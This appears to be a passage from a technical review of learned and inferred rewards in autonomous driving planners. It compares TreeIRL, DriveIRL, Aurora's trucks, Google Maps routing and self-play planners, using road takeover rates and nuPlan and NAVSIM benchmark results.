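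After 400 repetitions, the search passes up to 100 of the most explored plans to a scoring network. Tomov and colleagues trained this network on 1,360 hours of human driving, with the same kind of loss as DriveIRL's. The car needs a new plan at least ten times a second. When they guided the simulations in the third operation with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, each plan took over half a second, compared with about 10 milliseconds with the simple rule.

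TreeIRL uses two rewards. Its search maximises a hand-written reward that penalises collisions, small gaps, harsh movements and departures from the speed limit. TreeIRL then uses the inferred reward to pick the most human-like of the plans the search found. If the inferred reward is wrong, the ride may be uncomfortable or the car may follow the worst of these plans, but the search leaves few reckless plans to choose from.

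### Miles between takeovers in Las Vegas

Tomov and colleagues compared four planners on public roads around Las Vegas and in two sets of simulations. The number of takeovers in the table is calculated from the published mileages and rates.

| Planner | Miles driven autonomously | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover | Front collisions per simulation | Collisions per hard cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
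| DriveIRL | 64 | 45 | 1.43 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| DriveIRL with safety filter | 88 | 13 | 6.76 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Tree search alone | 116 | 15 | 7.68 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| TreeIRL | 268 | 15 | 17.89 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The last two rows give the best evidence about the inferred reward, because their planners differ only in whether the learned score chooses the final plan. Adding the score cut the takeover rate by a factor of 2.3. Each planner had only 15 takeovers, so the 95% confidence interval for this factor is wide, from about 1.1 to 4.7 if takeovers are independent. The effect on comfort is clearer. Testers recorded jerky driving once every 2.8 miles with the tree search alone and once every 13.4 miles with TreeIRL.

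Tomov and colleagues report that TreeIRL was about two orders of magnitude safer than DriveIRL, which is true of one kind of failure but not of takeovers as a whole.

| Reason for takeover | DriveIRL, 64 miles | TreeIRL, 268 miles | Improvement in miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 25 | 0 | over 100-fold |
| Another car cutting in | 12 | 0 | over 50-fold |
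| Traffic lights | 8 | 4 | 8-fold |
| All safety takeovers | 45 | 15 | 12-fold |

Even the 100-fold figure is uncertain. With no following failures in 268 miles, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 90 miles at 95% confidence, which would be a 35-fold improvement. The three named reasons account for all of DriveIRL's takeovers, but at least 11 of TreeIRL's 15 had other causes.

The planners compared with DriveIRL differed from it in how they refined their trajectories, as well as in their candidates. Both versions of DriveIRL used an optimiser that took 73 milliseconds on average in tests, while the other two planners used a simpler smoother that took about 15 milliseconds. The team chose whichever worked better for each type of planner, which is sensible engineering but makes it harder to tell what caused the improvement.

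DriveIRL did better than TreeIRL on braking comfort. A classifier that detects uncomfortable braking found one mild case in DriveIRL's 64 miles, compared with one every 16 miles for TreeIRL. The safety filter made DriveIRL much safer but also slower, and testers noted about once every three miles that the filtered version was driving too slowly.

### Why the simulations missed the difference

The four planners' takeover rates differed by a factor of 12 on the road, which the simulation results did little to predict. The rate of front collisions ranged only from 0.03 to 0.05 in 717 detailed simulations of the whole driving system. It was 0.01 for all four planners in 7,051 simpler simulations on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving.

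The planners' results differed more in harder scenarios, but their ranking did not match the one from the road tests. In 134 simulations of another car cutting in abruptly, the tree search alone crashed almost as often as DriveIRL. On the road, the tree search needed no takeovers for cut-ins in 116 miles, while DriveIRL needed 12 in 64 miles.

Part of the gap comes from what the tests measure. A safety driver takes over when the car seems unsafe, but when the team later simulated these cases without the takeover, a substantial number did not end in a collision. Tomov and colleagues argue that takeovers reflect how safe a passenger feels, which is reasonable to measure but differs from crash risk. The takeovers also made DriveIRL look less comfortable on the road than in simulation, because the safety driver often braked sharply.

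In the simulations, the other cars replay their recorded movements, so they may hit a test car from behind if it drives more slowly than the human did in the recording. Tomov and colleagues therefore treat rear collisions as a sign of slow driving rather than danger. In the detailed simulations, the filtered version of DriveIRL was hit from behind at a rate of 0.28, compared with 0.19 for TreeIRL.

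The road evidence has other limits:

- TreeIRL controls only the car's speed. It follows the centre of its lane and cannot change lanes or merge.
- The search assumes that other cars will do the same thing whatever TreeIRL does, and it considers only the most likely prediction of their movements.
- The four planners covered 536 miles between them, all in one metropolitan area.
- The researchers work for the company that developed the planners, and its test team decided what counted as unsafe.

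Because of the second limit, the tests evaluate an inferred reward only as part of the car's own objective. A separate network predicts other drivers' movements from recordings without inferring what they want. The results therefore provide no evidence on whether a car could use an inferred w to judge if another driver will let it merge.

Takeovers can also serve as training data. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle learned from a human supervisor's interventions. The number of takeovers fell at first, rose when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and then fell again. After about 80,000 training steps, the vehicle completed its training route without help. Like Expert Intervention Learning, this method does not recover a separate reward.

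### Driverless trucks with a learned reward

The largest known use of an inferred reward on public roads is in Aurora's freight trucks. The company's co-founder, Drew Bagnell, describes a design similar to DriveIRL's in *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024). He also helped develop maximum-margin planning and maximum causal entropy. Aurora's system proposes many trajectories, ranks them many times per second and follows the best. It learns how to rank them by applying maximum entropy IRL to expert drivers' choices. In *AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024), Bagnell writes that Aurora had publicly discussed using this approach on the road for years.

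Aurora supplements demonstrations with fixed rules from its engineers, such as never leaving the roadway and never avoiding one collision by causing another. These rules are meant for rare events, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on a motorway, when expert demonstrations may not exist or experts may make mistakes. Bagnell argues that learning the rules from data would be slow, expensive and error-prone when engineers can simply write them down. When demonstrations are missing or uninformative, people also label simulated scenes with the behaviour they prefer.

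Aurora's trucks had driven more than three million autonomous miles under supervision before the company began carrying freight without a driver, according to The Robot Report. In *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, Paxton (2026) gives a total of 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026, which presumably counts only driverless miles. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that the company was expanding the service in July with a new generation of trucks.

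This is important evidence that a vehicle with a learned reward can work commercially, at least on known freight routes, but it is weak evidence about the reward itself. The description of the method comes from the company and dates from 2024, so the system may have changed since. None of these accounts gives takeover or crash rates with and without the learned ranking, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the trucks' safety comes from the reward rather than from the fixed rules, the sensors or the choice of routes.

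### Route planning in Google Maps

Inferred rewards affect many more people through navigation, where mistakes matter less. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the route-preference model that Rawat and Rust cite. The model covers a road network with hundreds of millions of states, too many for the methods that worked on taxi data from Pittsburgh.

The researchers compressed the network and divided it into regions that computers could process in parallel. They also found that policies that allow for randomness in drivers' choices are more robust than planners that find a single best route, but need much more computation. Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, lets engineers balance robustness against computation by adjusting how far ahead it plans. The resulting policy improved route quality by 16% to 24% worldwide.

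This result shows that IRL can be useful at a very large scale, with demonstrations taken from people's actual journeys. But a bad route usually delays the driver by only a few minutes, and the driver still decides when to brake and whether a gap is safe.

### Planners trained on designed rewards

The strongest results on nuPlan in 2026 come from planners that infer no reward. *DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, starts with a policy called DriveRL that learns to drive by trial and error in simulation. Recordings of human driving supply only the starting scenes and the goals. At each step, the reward is

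r = penalty for a collision or leaving the road + bonus for reaching the goal + (1/110) × q₁q₂q₃q₄q₅q₆

The scores q₁ to q₆ run from 0 to 1 and measure lane keeping, comfort, speeding, time to collision and similar qualities. Because they are multiplied, good scores on the others cannot offset a very poor score on one. A collision or leaving the road ends the run, and the last two terms are then zero.

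The next table compares DriveRL with a replay of the human driver's recorded trajectory, using nuPlan's score out of 100 for safety, progress, comfort and compliance with rules.

| Test set | Human, other cars replayed | DriveRL, other cars replayed | Human, other cars react | DriveRL, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 80.3 | 94.3 |
| Test14-hard | 86.0 | 90.0 | 68.8 | 89.2 |
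| Test14-random | 94.0 | 94.5 | 75.9 | 95.0 |

DriveRL scored higher in every test, but the large differences in the last two columns are misleading. In those tests the other cars react, so they no longer move as they did in the recording, and the replayed human cannot respond to them. The columns with replayed traffic are a fairer comparison, and there DriveRL leads by 0.5 to 4 points.

DriveRL also receives the exact positions of nearby road users. DriveZero, a planner that uses only cameras, learns by copying DriveRL. On another benchmark, NAVSIM, its best version scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. The humans had perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while DriveZero scored 99.2 and 99.4. Its overall score was higher because it made more progress, so whether it drove better than the humans depends on how progress should be weighted against safety,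 which is the kind of problem IRL is meant to solve.

The designed reward has weaknesses similar to those Knox and colleagues found in earlier work. A collision costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 0.5. Perfect driving over a full 22-second run earns another 1 point, and a stationary car earns the same if it also gets perfect marks. A car that reaches its goal earns 1.5, and one that crashes halfway through the run, before reaching the goal, earns −0.5. Ignoring discounting, the reward therefore favours driving over staying put as long as the chance of such a crash is below one in four. No sensible passenger would accept that trade-off, although the trained policy crashes far less often than that.

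The reward also has no penalty for running red lights. In a separate experiment, a policy that had traffic lights in its input but received no such penalty had a violation rate of 3.88%, counting only scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light. An engineer can easily add the penalty, but must first notice that it is missing.

### Self-play and the behaviour of other drivers

Other teams train a policy against copies of itself, a method called self-play. The simulated traffic then improves along with the policy, and nobody has to model human drivers first. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained planners this way from scratch, using recordings only for road maps and varying the reward weights between episodes. Among fully learned policies, one of their planners ranked first on both Val14 and InterPlan, a set of rare and difficult interactions.

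Self-play also trains a policy in recovering from mistakes, which careful drivers seldom demonstrate. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), two versions of the same planner start near the edge of the road. The one trained by self-play slows down and steers back into its lane, while the one trained by behaviour cloning drifts off the road.

Recorded human driving still has some value. DriveZero's camera planner scored 93.9 on NAVSIM when trained on human trajectories, slightly better than the 93.6 it scored when trained on DriveRL's trajectories for the same goals. Training on DriveRL's trajectories gave the higher score, 94.4, only when they also included trajectories to other goals, which recordings cannot provide.

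In Tomov and colleagues' nuPlan tests, a self-play planner called Gigaflow left the road about ten times as often as TreeIRL and met the comfort limits in 38% of simulations, compared with 98% for TreeIRL. The comparison may be unfair to Gigaflow because Motional had to build its own version without access to the original code. Gigaflow's developers reported a much stronger result on nuPlan.

Nearly all the evidence for designed rewards comes from simulation. Xiaomi has driven a small fleet with DriveRL in real traffic, including on a crowded urban road, but *DriveZero* gives no mileage or takeover rate. In the Las Vegas results, four planners with the same collision rate on nuPlan differed 12-fold on the road, so a lead of a few points on the benchmark may be weak evidence of which planner is safer in traffic.

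Even so, these planners add considerably to Jaeger and colleagues' evidence that a car does not need to learn its own objective from demonstrations. An engineer can write collisions, lane keeping and speed limits directly into the objective, and TreeIRL and Aurora's trucks also rely on hand-written terms and rules for much of their safety. In both systems, the learned reward mainly makes the driving more human-like. Passengers notice this, and other road users find the vehicles easier to predict.

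The case for inferring other drivers' rewards is less affected. On nuPlan, the other cars either replay a recording or follow a simple car-following rule, so a planner can score well without modelling what human drivers want. Xiaomi found that self-play barely changed DriveRL's benchmark score but used self-play for the road version because real drivers respond to the car in ways that simulated ones do not. In self-play, however, the other cars are copies of the policy with designed rewards. A policy that learned to merge among its copies may rely on a gap opening when a human driver would close it.
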